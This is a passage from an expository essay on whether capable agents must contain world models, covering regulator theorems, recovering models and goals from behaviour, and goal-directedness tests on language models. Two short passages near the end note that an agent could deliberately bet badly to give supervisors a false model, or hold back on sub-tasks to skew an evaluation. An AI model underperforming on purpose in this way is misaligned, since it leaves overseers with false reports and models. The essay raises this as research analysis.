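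In Wentworth's general version, the regulator receives evidence, stores something in memory, later learns which task it faces, and then acts. Wentworth proves that the memory must have exactly one state for each distinct belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over the system's states. The proof assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as it can, and that the tasks are varied enough for any two different beliefs to call for different actions in at least one task. A belief state was already known to be sufficient for choosing well, and the proof shows that it is also necessary under these conditions.

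I think this is a much better argument for models than the original. It has an obvious application to machine learning, where the training data is the early evidence, the network's weights are the memory and each new input is the task. Wentworth expected the theorem to cover most network architectures if the variables are matched up carefully. However, the proof requires a system that is exactly optimal and uses no more memory than it needs, and real networks meet neither condition exactly. Later theorems relax the optimality requirement and recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's policy. A reader of Wentworth's post objected that the memory doesn't encode the belief on its own. A note that reads "4" conveys a probability only together with the rule the day operator uses to interpret it.

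Wentworth's conditions also separate the model from the goal. The regulator needs a model because it doesn't yet know which task it will face, so the stored belief can't depend on the task. For example, the night operator's note would be just as useful to a saboteur. Training an agent on many different tasks should push it towards a general-purpose model, but the developer will have to get the agent's goals right by some other means.

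### Cancelling a disturbance

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. If a controller removes all lasting error, even when the equipment it controls differs somewhat from its specification, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

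Suppose a disturbance pushes a room's temperature off target by 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 degrees, in a repeating cycle. At each step the controller applies a correction and can measure only the error that remains. It can calculate the disturbance by adding this error to its correction.

The simplest controller of this kind is an integrator, which adds each new error to its current correction, so its next correction always equals the last disturbance. It cancels a constant disturbance completely after one step. Against the six-step cycle, it leaves errors of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0, which are as large as they would be with no controller.

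But each value in the cycle equals the previous value minus the one before it:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - d_{t-1}$$

A controller that applies this rule to the last two disturbances gets every later correction right. Once the error reaches zero, the measurements contain no new information, but the correction has to keep changing in the right rhythm, so the controller must generate that rhythm itself. The size and timing of the cycle don't have to be built in, because the controller can get them from the errors in the first few steps. For a sine wave of known frequency $\omega$ in continuous time, Sontag gives the corresponding rule as $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -\omega^2 x_1$, where $x_1$ is the signal.

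A regulator driven by its own errors can eliminate them permanently when the disturbance follows a known rule. Conant and Ashby thought such a regulator could never be perfect, because a cow's blood, for example, has to cool slightly before the temperature centre in its brain can respond. Their argument does hold for a disturbance like a sudden cold wind.

The principle needs some condition beyond successful control. As Sontag notes, a system that outputs zero whatever happens has no lasting error and no internal model. Francis and Wonham exclude such cases by requiring the controller to keep working when the equipment changes. Sontag instead requires the output to react at first to a change in the disturbance, which suits biology better. The bacterium *E. coli* reacts to a change in a chemical's concentration and then returns to its usual level of activity. Sontag finds an integrator in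 a standard model of how it does so.

A bigger practical problem is that the copy has to be exact. If the true cycle lasts seven steps, a controller built for six lets about a quarter of the disturbance through. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, consider this the bottleneck of the theory, because real environments seldom have one correct setting. Integrators don't need one, and most industrial controllers exist to provide integral control.

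Thobani doubts that even this principle is about models in any interesting sense. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a very general version. In it, a controller has an internal model if its states faithfully mirror those of the outside process and if it runs by itself while there is no error. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets this definition, because its length is different for each height of the ground. Thobani would also require a model to make predictions that represent something outside it and that help to explain the agent's success. The spring fails this test, but the six-step controller arguably passes it, because it works out each push before it arrives.

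Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect this kind of model to beliefs. Suppose the error has vanished and the controller's last two corrections were 1 and 1. An observer could interpret this as a belief that the next disturbance will be 0. More generally, each controller state is compatible with some set of world states, and an observer can interpret it as the belief that the world is in one of those states. Baltieri and colleagues prove that, under the principle's assumptions, these beliefs change over time according to a version of Bayesian reasoning that tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are.

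This is a very limited kind of reasoning, because new observations never change the controller's beliefs, and no state of the world is compatible with two different controller states. Baltieri and colleagues also criticise the assumption that a controller can ignore its input while it is on target. If a room's temperature fluctuates randomly, a controller that has to keep it within a set range must keep reacting even when the temperature is in that range, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

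### Beliefs that an observer can assign

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers drop that assumption. Their agent is a Moore machine, with a set of internal states, a rule $r(x)$ that gives the action in each state $x$, and a rule $u(x,s)$ that gives the next state after a sensor reading $s$. The environment has its own state $y$, and each action produces a new $y$ and a sensor reading. An observer chooses a good set $G$, the combinations $(x,y)$ that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ has a non-empty subset $R$, called a regulating set, that the system never leaves once it is inside.

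A thermostat with two states, "on" and "off", illustrates this. At each step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, which switches the heater on, and "warm" at 20 or above, which switches it off. Let the good set be all temperatures from 18 to 22. The largest regulating set pairs "on" with 18 to 21 degrees and "off" with 19 to 22. It excludes "on" at 22, because the room would warm to 23, and "off" at 18, because it would cool to 17.

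The belief map assigns to each state of the agent the environment states that the regulating set pairs with it:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

So when the thermostat is on, the observer credits it with the belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. After one step of heating, the room must be between 19 and 22. If the sensor reads "cold", only 19 is possible, and the thermostat stays on, where its belief includes 19. If the sensor reads "warm", the room is at 20, 21 or 22, and the thermostat switches off, where its belief includes all three. The new belief is vaguer than it could be, but the definition allows an agent to forget, as long as it doesn't rule out something that is still possible.

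Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can in this way assign it beliefs that update consistently, imply that the goal is being met, and are non-empty in at least one state. The agent doesn't have to be optimal or see the whole environment. The proof is short because its two halves are the same fact stated differently. If the system never leaves $R$, every temperature the current belief allows leads to one that the next belief allows.

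The drawback of this generality is that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the agent. The combinations "on at 19" and "off at 20" form a smaller regulating set, and an observer who uses it will describe the same thermostat as always certain of the temperature. Nothing about the thermostat determines which description is right. The model also doesn't have to match the true environment, and a simpler one may make more sense of the behaviour. The observer also chooses the good set, and the thermostat would still be a good regulator if that set's limits were 10 and 30 degrees.

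Some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief. The same is true of the furnace stuck on full. At the other extreme, a detective has to change their mind as clues come in. Since the theorem covers the doorstop as well as the detective, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a regulator's designer must begin by building a model.

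The furnace's constant response works as long as the goal is a building that is too hot. If the owner might ask for a comfortable building tomorrow, no constant response will work, and the regulator has to respond to the weather.

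## World models recovered from the choices of capable agents

An agent's choices can reveal what it believes about its environment, provided an observer knows its costs. Suppose the observer knows the costs in the machine example (10 for running a faulty machine, 3 for a repair and 1 for an inspection) but nothing about the alarm. The observer tells the operator what fraction of machines are faulty, gradually raises that fraction, and watches how the operator responds to an alarm. The operator inspects until the fraction passes 2/11 and repairs from then on. With these costs, repairing becomes better than inspecting when the probability of a fault reaches 2/3, so at the switch the operator must put the odds of a fault after an alarm at 2 to 1. Before the alarm, the odds were 2 to 9. The operator must therefore believe that a faulty machine is nine times as likely to set off the alarm as a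 sound one.

The operator's choices when the alarm stays silent give a second equation. In that case, the operator switches from running the machine to inspecting it once the fraction of faulty machines passes 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. Given the costs, inspecting becomes the better choice at a fault probability of 1/7, or odds of 1 to 6, so silence must divide the odds by nine. Both equations hold only if the alarm goes off for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones.

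An observer can infer these figures less exactly from an operator who chooses slightly badly. If the operator's average loss may be up to 0.02 above the minimum, the switch after an alarm can come anywhere between 0.164 and 0.2, and the observer can conclude only that the ratio is between 8 and about 10.2. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that extend this trick to general methods for computing a world model from an agent's behaviour, and they conclude that a sufficiently capable agent must have such a model.

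### Coping with changes to the environment

A thermostat keeps a room warm without any apparent understanding of heating. Levine suggests testing this by connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat would turn on the air conditioner and make the room colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable after any such rewiring would have to keep track of what each device does.

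The kind of model it would need is a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, $\mathrm{pa}_i$. The tables multiply to give the probability of any complete situation:

$$P(v_1,\ldots,v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

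An intervention replaces one variable's table and leaves the others unchanged. For example, smoke is evidence of fire, but smoke from a smoke machine is not, because the machine replaces the usual cause of smoke.

Records alone often can't establish the direction of a causal arrow. The same counts of alarms and faults could arise because faults set off the alarm or because the alarm's vibration damages machines. Suppose someone sets the alarm off by hand. If faults cause alarms, the probability of a fault stays at 0.2, and the best action is to inspect. If alarms cause faults, the probability rises to 0.692, and the best action is to repair. An operator who reliably chooses the best action here has the direction right, and an observer can infer the direction from that choice.

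Richens and Everitt prove a general version in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent sees some of the variables, is told which intervention is in force, and chooses a policy for a utility function that the observer knows. The interventions may fix a variable, shift or flip its value, mix such changes at random, or hide an observation from the agent. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under all these interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal network of all the variables that influence its utility. The error is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, though some weak causal links may be missing. The proof uses switch points like the operator's, with random mixtures of interventions in place of the fraction of faulty machines.

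The network recovered from the agent's decisions alone even includes causal relations among variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal network is enough to choose policies with low regret. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so can assess their risks well only by knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

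The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. It can fail when particular numerical values hide a variable. For example, a variable might change the spread of some quantity but not its average, when utility depends only on the average. The theorem also requires that no single policy be best for all possible values of the environment's probabilities. This condition excludes the furnace stuck on full, which satisfied the good regulator theorem.

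Two other conditions limit the result more severely. The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and few real agents do. Its decision also must not change the variables that determine its utility, so the theorem covers classifying an image but not most control problems. Strictly speaking, it doesn't even cover the thermostat, whose output changes the temperature. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, indicates that it has been extended.

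The assumption that the agent knows which intervention is in force is less restrictive than it seems, because adapting to an unannounced change is harder and requires at least as much knowledge. An agent can adapt to such changes by keeping a joint belief about the hidden state and what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* proves that the best achievable payoff is then still a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief, as in an ordinary POMDP.

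### Betting on transitions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, whereas the doctor keeps the same goal in a changed environment. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can offer alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repair steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to some depth, is at least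 $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that pulling a lever frees a jammed machine, and the true figure is 0.3. The machine jams again from time to time, so the robot can try repeatedly. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

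- press the green button, then pull the lever on the jammed machine 50 times and free it at most $k$ times;
- press the red button, then pull the lever on the jammed machine 50 times and free it more than $k$ times.

The first button commits the robot to a bet on how often the lever will work. The chance of at most 14 successes is 0.447, and the chance of at most 15 is 0.569. A perfect agent therefore presses red for every $k$ up to 14 and green from 15 onwards. Dividing the switch point by the number of attempts gives $15/50 = 0.3$. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because at both 14 and 15 the worse bet has less than nine-tenths of the better bet's chance of winning.

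The algorithm does this for every combination of a state, an action and a next state. Each attempt uses two sub-goals (getting to the right state and acting, then landing or not landing in the next state), and the first button adds one more, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues prove that for an agent with failure rate at most $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$, the estimate $\hat p$ of a transition probability $p$ satisfies

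$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, and at most 0.07 at depth 101. The errors in the lever example are smaller than these bounds, at 0.1 with five attempts and zero with 50.

The bound shrinks with depth for any failure rate below 1. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001 must get the lever's probability right to within about 0.065. The guarantee is weakest for rare events, including the disasters that someone inspecting the model may want to find. If pulling the lever wrecks the machine one time in a hundred, the chance of 50 pulls without a wreck is about 0.605, so even a perfect agent will bet on "never" and the algorithm will report a probability of zero.

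The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If every goal must be achieved in the very next state, the best policy is to take the action most likely to achieve it, which requires only a ranking of the actions. A robot can know that the lever works more often than a kick without knowing whether the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.06 and 0.05. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate goals places no limit on any single transition probability, because the policy is always compatible with an environment in which every action has the same effect. Longer goals can reveal more because the agent's first action can commit it to a prediction about what a later action will do.

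### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each length of record, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They used a simpler version of the algorithm, in which the agent chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. With the lever, for instance, a perfect agent prefers to bet on two successes (probability 0.09) over ten failures (0.028), but on ten failures over three successes (0.027). These two choices imply that the lever's probability of success is between about 0.245 and 0.302.

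The average error in the recovered transition probabilities was:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals gave better estimates, but the improvement levelled off, at a much higher error for agents with little experience. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own world models, since querying an agent can't recover knowledge it doesn't have.

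Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the highest failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound was useless. The world models could still be recovered, and the average error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the goal depth an agent could handle with a low average failure rate. This is encouraging because real agents also tend to do well on most tasks and fail badly on a few.

The experiment shows that questioning can recover a hidden model. It doesn't test the more striking claim that an agent built without a model must acquire one, because each agent in the experiment learned an explicit model from its record and planned with it. Richens and colleagues only hid that model from the algorithm.

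### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but many real policies are random. Cifuentes proves that recovery still works for a random policy if the failure rate is below 1/2. This limit is natural because an agent that tosses a fair coin before every bet achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker than the original, with the error bound for the lever at depth 101 rising from about 0.07 to 0.11.

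The second extension covers agents that can't see the state. The theorem still holds even if every state looks the same and the agent has no idea where it is, because the goals in the original proof have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the jammed machine and pull the lever as often as the goal requires, so navigating skilfully wouldn't improve its chances. The agent needs judgement only for its first decision, when it has to work out which bet is likelier to succeed.

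This finding makes the original theorem less surprising. The proof relies on goals that are effectively bets, testing whether the agent knows how likely outcomes are, although the paper's title suggests that an agent needs a model to navigate and complete tasks competently. An agent that answers enough questions about probabilities correctly obviously has information about them. The theorem still applies to any agent that is good at all goals up to a certain depth, since those goals include the bets, but an agent could be very useful without being good at such bets.

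Cifuentes also points out that the goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in the environment where everything looks the same could be perfect while knowing nothing about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

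A third result, by Cifuentes, uses much simpler bets. At depth 101, the original goal for the lever is a choice among all possible sequences of 50 successes and failures, of which there are more than a quadrillion. Cifuentes uses only two sequences per goal, a run of successes and a run of failures, and proves that the error for a deterministic agent with a failure rate below 1/2 then falls as $\log n / n$, faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

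### Average performance and memory

The agents in the experiment did well on average without meeting any worst-case standard. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that average performance is indeed enough. Take a bet on an event with probability 0.8. An agent that backs the wrong side a fifth of the time wins 68% of its bets, against 80% for a perfect agent, so its relative shortfall is 0.15. In general, if the event's probability differs from one half by $m$ and the agent backs the wrong side with probability $w$, the shortfall is

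$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

An agent with a low average shortfall will therefore rarely be wrong about bets whose odds aren't close to even. The recovered model's error, averaged over all transitions, then depends on the average shortfall and the depth of the goals, and a few complete failures don't increase it much.

For agents that can't see the state, Nayebi uses bets about future observations, such as whether the alarm will sound if the operator runs the machine twice. Simple yes-or-no bets are not enough here, because Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the best side of every bet is the same. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. Varying that chance until the agent switches reveals the event's probability, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern find the utility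 of an outcome in their proof.

Nayebi's most useful result is that an agent with low average regret must remember differences between histories that affect its predictions, if those differences come up often enough. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both has to bet the same way each time, so it wins half its bets on average when it could have won 80%. Nayebi's result requires only good average performance, whereas Wentworth's result about what a regulator must store assumed that the regulator was exactly optimal.

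However, an agent has to remember only the distinctions that its tasks test. If two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tasks and neither remembers more than those tasks require, their memories will match, apart from how they label the contents. Agents trained on different tasks may remember different things.

None of these methods answers counterfactual questions about a single case. A model may give the correct probability of a breakdown with and without a repair, but still not determine whether the machine that broke down yesterday would have kept working if someone had repaired it beforehand.

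### What it means to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could compute the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices for every goal. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A printed table that gave the right first action for every possible goal would also contain a model in this sense.

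Finding a world model inside an agent takes different evidence from recovering one from its choices. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predictions changed to match the altered board. The theorems give researchers a reason to expect the information in a world model to be somewhere in a general agent, since the agent's internal activity determines its choices, but they don't indicate where to look or what form the information will take.

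The two kinds of competence also require different models. An agent that can achieve any goal in the ordinary workshop needs to know how likely each combination of faults and alarms is after each action, but not whether faults cause alarms or alarms cause faults. An agent that still performs well after someone disconnects the alarm must know which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

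Richens and colleagues argue mainly against advocates of model-free agents, which learn what to do without learning to predict the consequences. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that such agents could produce all intelligent behaviour, because the world is its own best model. Model-free agents appeal partly because accurate models of complicated environments are very hard to learn. Richens and colleagues reply that this difficulty is unavoidable, because an agent that can handle a wide range of long tasks has learned a model.

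This reply is only partly successful. The theorem constrains the finished agent but doesn't settle how to train it, so an advocate of model-free training can accept that a good enough agent will end up with an implicit model and still hold that building one explicitly is a waste of effort. But the advocate must give up the hope that an agent could be general in an environment too complicated for it to learn. In such an environment, an agent would have to keep learning as it acted or settle for a narrower range of tasks.

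Richens and colleagues also hope that extracted models will help make AI systems safer. Many proposals for checking an agent's plans in advance need an accurate model of the environment, and an agent may come to understand its environment better than its supervisors do. If the supervisors could extract the agent's model, they could use it to check the agent's plans, and the guarantee on the model's accuracy improves as the agent becomes more capable at long tasks.

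Recovering an agent's world model from its choices is difficult in practice. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each of which needs its own series of bets, and nobody has a comparable list of states for the real world. We also don't know how many experiments the causal method would need if each one showed only a single action sampled from a random policy, and Levine describes this as an open problem. The methods also assume that the agent sincerely pursues whatever goal it is given, so an agent that deliberately bet badly would give its supervisors a false model.

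The accuracy of the recovered model also depends on how well the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose a repair costs the operator 4, but the observer believes it costs 3. After an alarm, the operator will switch from inspecting to repairing when the fraction of faulty machines passes 1/4. The observer will conclude that the operator thinks alarms are six times as likely from a faulty machine as from a working one, although the operator correctly believes they are nine times as likely.

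## Can a system's goals be read off its behaviour?

The same choices fit more than one combination of costs and beliefs, so an observer who is wrong about what repairs cost the operator will also be wrong about the operator's beliefs. The methods for recovering a world model therefore need the goal as an input. Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle.

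Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, is the search for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour in a known environment. Suppose an operator with no alarm switches from running to inspecting when the probability of a fault passes 1/7, and from inspecting to repairing at 2/3. Let a breakdown cost $b$, a repair $r$ and an inspection $i$. If the operator is rational, then $b/7 = i + r/7$ at the first switch and $i + 2r/3 = r$ at the second, so the costs must be in the ratio 10 to 3 to 1. Their scale remains unknown, but doubling every cost would change no decision. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain rewards for training artificial agents, and engineers now use the method to predict trajectories for self-driving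 cars. Many versions allow for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones, which will be mistaken for preferences if the method doesn't account for them.

### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent's mistakes and its reward can't be inferred together from behaviour alone. The paper represents all of an agent's rationality and bias as a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner for which $p(R) = \pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

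Take an operator who can only repair or run the machine, and who repairs after an alarm and runs it otherwise. At least three pairs explain this:

| Description | Reward after an alarm | Reward after silence | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | repair −3, run −6.92 | repair −3, run −0.27 | highest reward |
| Anti-rational, reversed reward | repair 3, run 6.92 | repair 3, run 0.27 | lowest reward |
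| Reflex | all zero | all zero | alarm: repair; silence: run |

An assistant that accepted the first description would help keep the machines working, while one that accepted the second would start breaking them, because it would believe that the operator wants breakdowns but is very bad at causing them.

More observations don't solve the problem. If the price of a repair rises to 8, the rational operator will run the machine even after an alarm, while the fixed reflex will still repair it. But the anti-rational operator switches at the same price as the rational one, and a longer reflex that takes the price into account can imitate both. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

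Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The reflex comes close to this minimum because it is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The anti-rational description needs only two more minus signs than the rational one, so simplicity can hardly distinguish any reward function from its opposite. These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as length makes no difference.

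They also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the reflex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those buyers has to specify how much of each bid was bias, which the bids alone do not determine. Judgements of what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and sometimes within one person from day to day.

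People nevertheless judge each other's aims and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and that a machine would need some of these too. Without them, a machine that guesses wrong can do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst policy could under any reward function.

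### Telling a goal from a reflex

A more modest aim is to find out whether a system has a goal at all. Most attempts build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating something as having beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a Bayesian comparison. A "device" is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a goal, possibly with mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the probability that a weighted average of all the device descriptions gives to the observed behaviour, and $M_g$ the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds start out equally likely, then

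$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

In their experiments a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its previous move and the contents of the cell in front, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the surprise of its path was 18.16 under the device hypothesis and 11.31 under the agent hypothesis, so the odds in favour of "agent" were $e^{6.85}$, or about 944 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the surprise was 18.01 for "device" and 37.48 for "agent", which overwhelmingly favours "device". A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36 was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to get to.

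Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't there for that purpose and wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse on the middle of three squares can go left or right. The squares are icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that was going right to get the cheese will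 start going left, but one that simply turns right will not. A further test can show whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these correctly identify every decision and every goal variable in a system, but the proof assumes that each agent maximises its expected utility under every intervention. An anti-rational mouse, which minimises its expected utility, would respond to every change in the same way if its utility function were reversed. The experiments therefore show that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it.

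The two tests can give opposite answers about the same system. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to positions, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. But a trained network with frozen weights generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the training process as an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different network. Similarly, they count a thermostat's designers as agents, but not the thermostat. This suggests that anyone looking for the source of a simple system's goals should examine how it came about as well as what it does.

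MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. For a given utility function, they consider every level of success an agent could achieve and take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. In a Markov decision process these policies, $\pi_\beta$, differ only in a rationality parameter $\beta$. It is zero for random behaviour, infinite for perfect behaviour, and negative for an agent that tends to minimise its utility. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess among $|A|$ actions does:

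$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so $\pi_\beta$ goes towards the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$. The best prediction is 0.8, at $\beta = \ln 2$, and its average surprise is

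$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.50.$$

A coin toss has an average surprise of 0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, with $\beta = -\ln 2$. MacDermott and colleagues say the measure could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but the mouse would still score 0.19 for the opposite utility function, so the ambiguity between a reward and its reversal would remain.

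The score also depends heavily on what the utility function may refer to. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always turns right scores zero with respect to the cheese. It scores 0.69 with respect to its own movements, because a utility function that rewards turning right predicts them perfectly. Every deterministic policy can get the maximum score this way, just as Shah's utility functions over whole histories can fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. Researchers have to propose an outcome in the world that the system might be pursuing, and a low score may only mean that they proposed the wrong one.

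### Tests on language models

A language model that does a task badly may lack the ability rather than the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score compares the model's actual return with what it would get by acting at random and by making full use of its abilities:

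$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

If random choices give a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would give an 18 cm tower, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 2/3.

The models had to build towers from three, four or five simulated blocks. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two of the blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. In other tasks it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on the parts of a task, such as measuring one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests. They tested eight models from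 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

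These scores measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A low score might reflect a competing goal that the model acquired in training, such as keeping answers short. The method also assumes that models try at least as hard on the separate parts as on the whole. A model that held back on the parts would seem less capable than it is, and its goal-directedness score would be too high.

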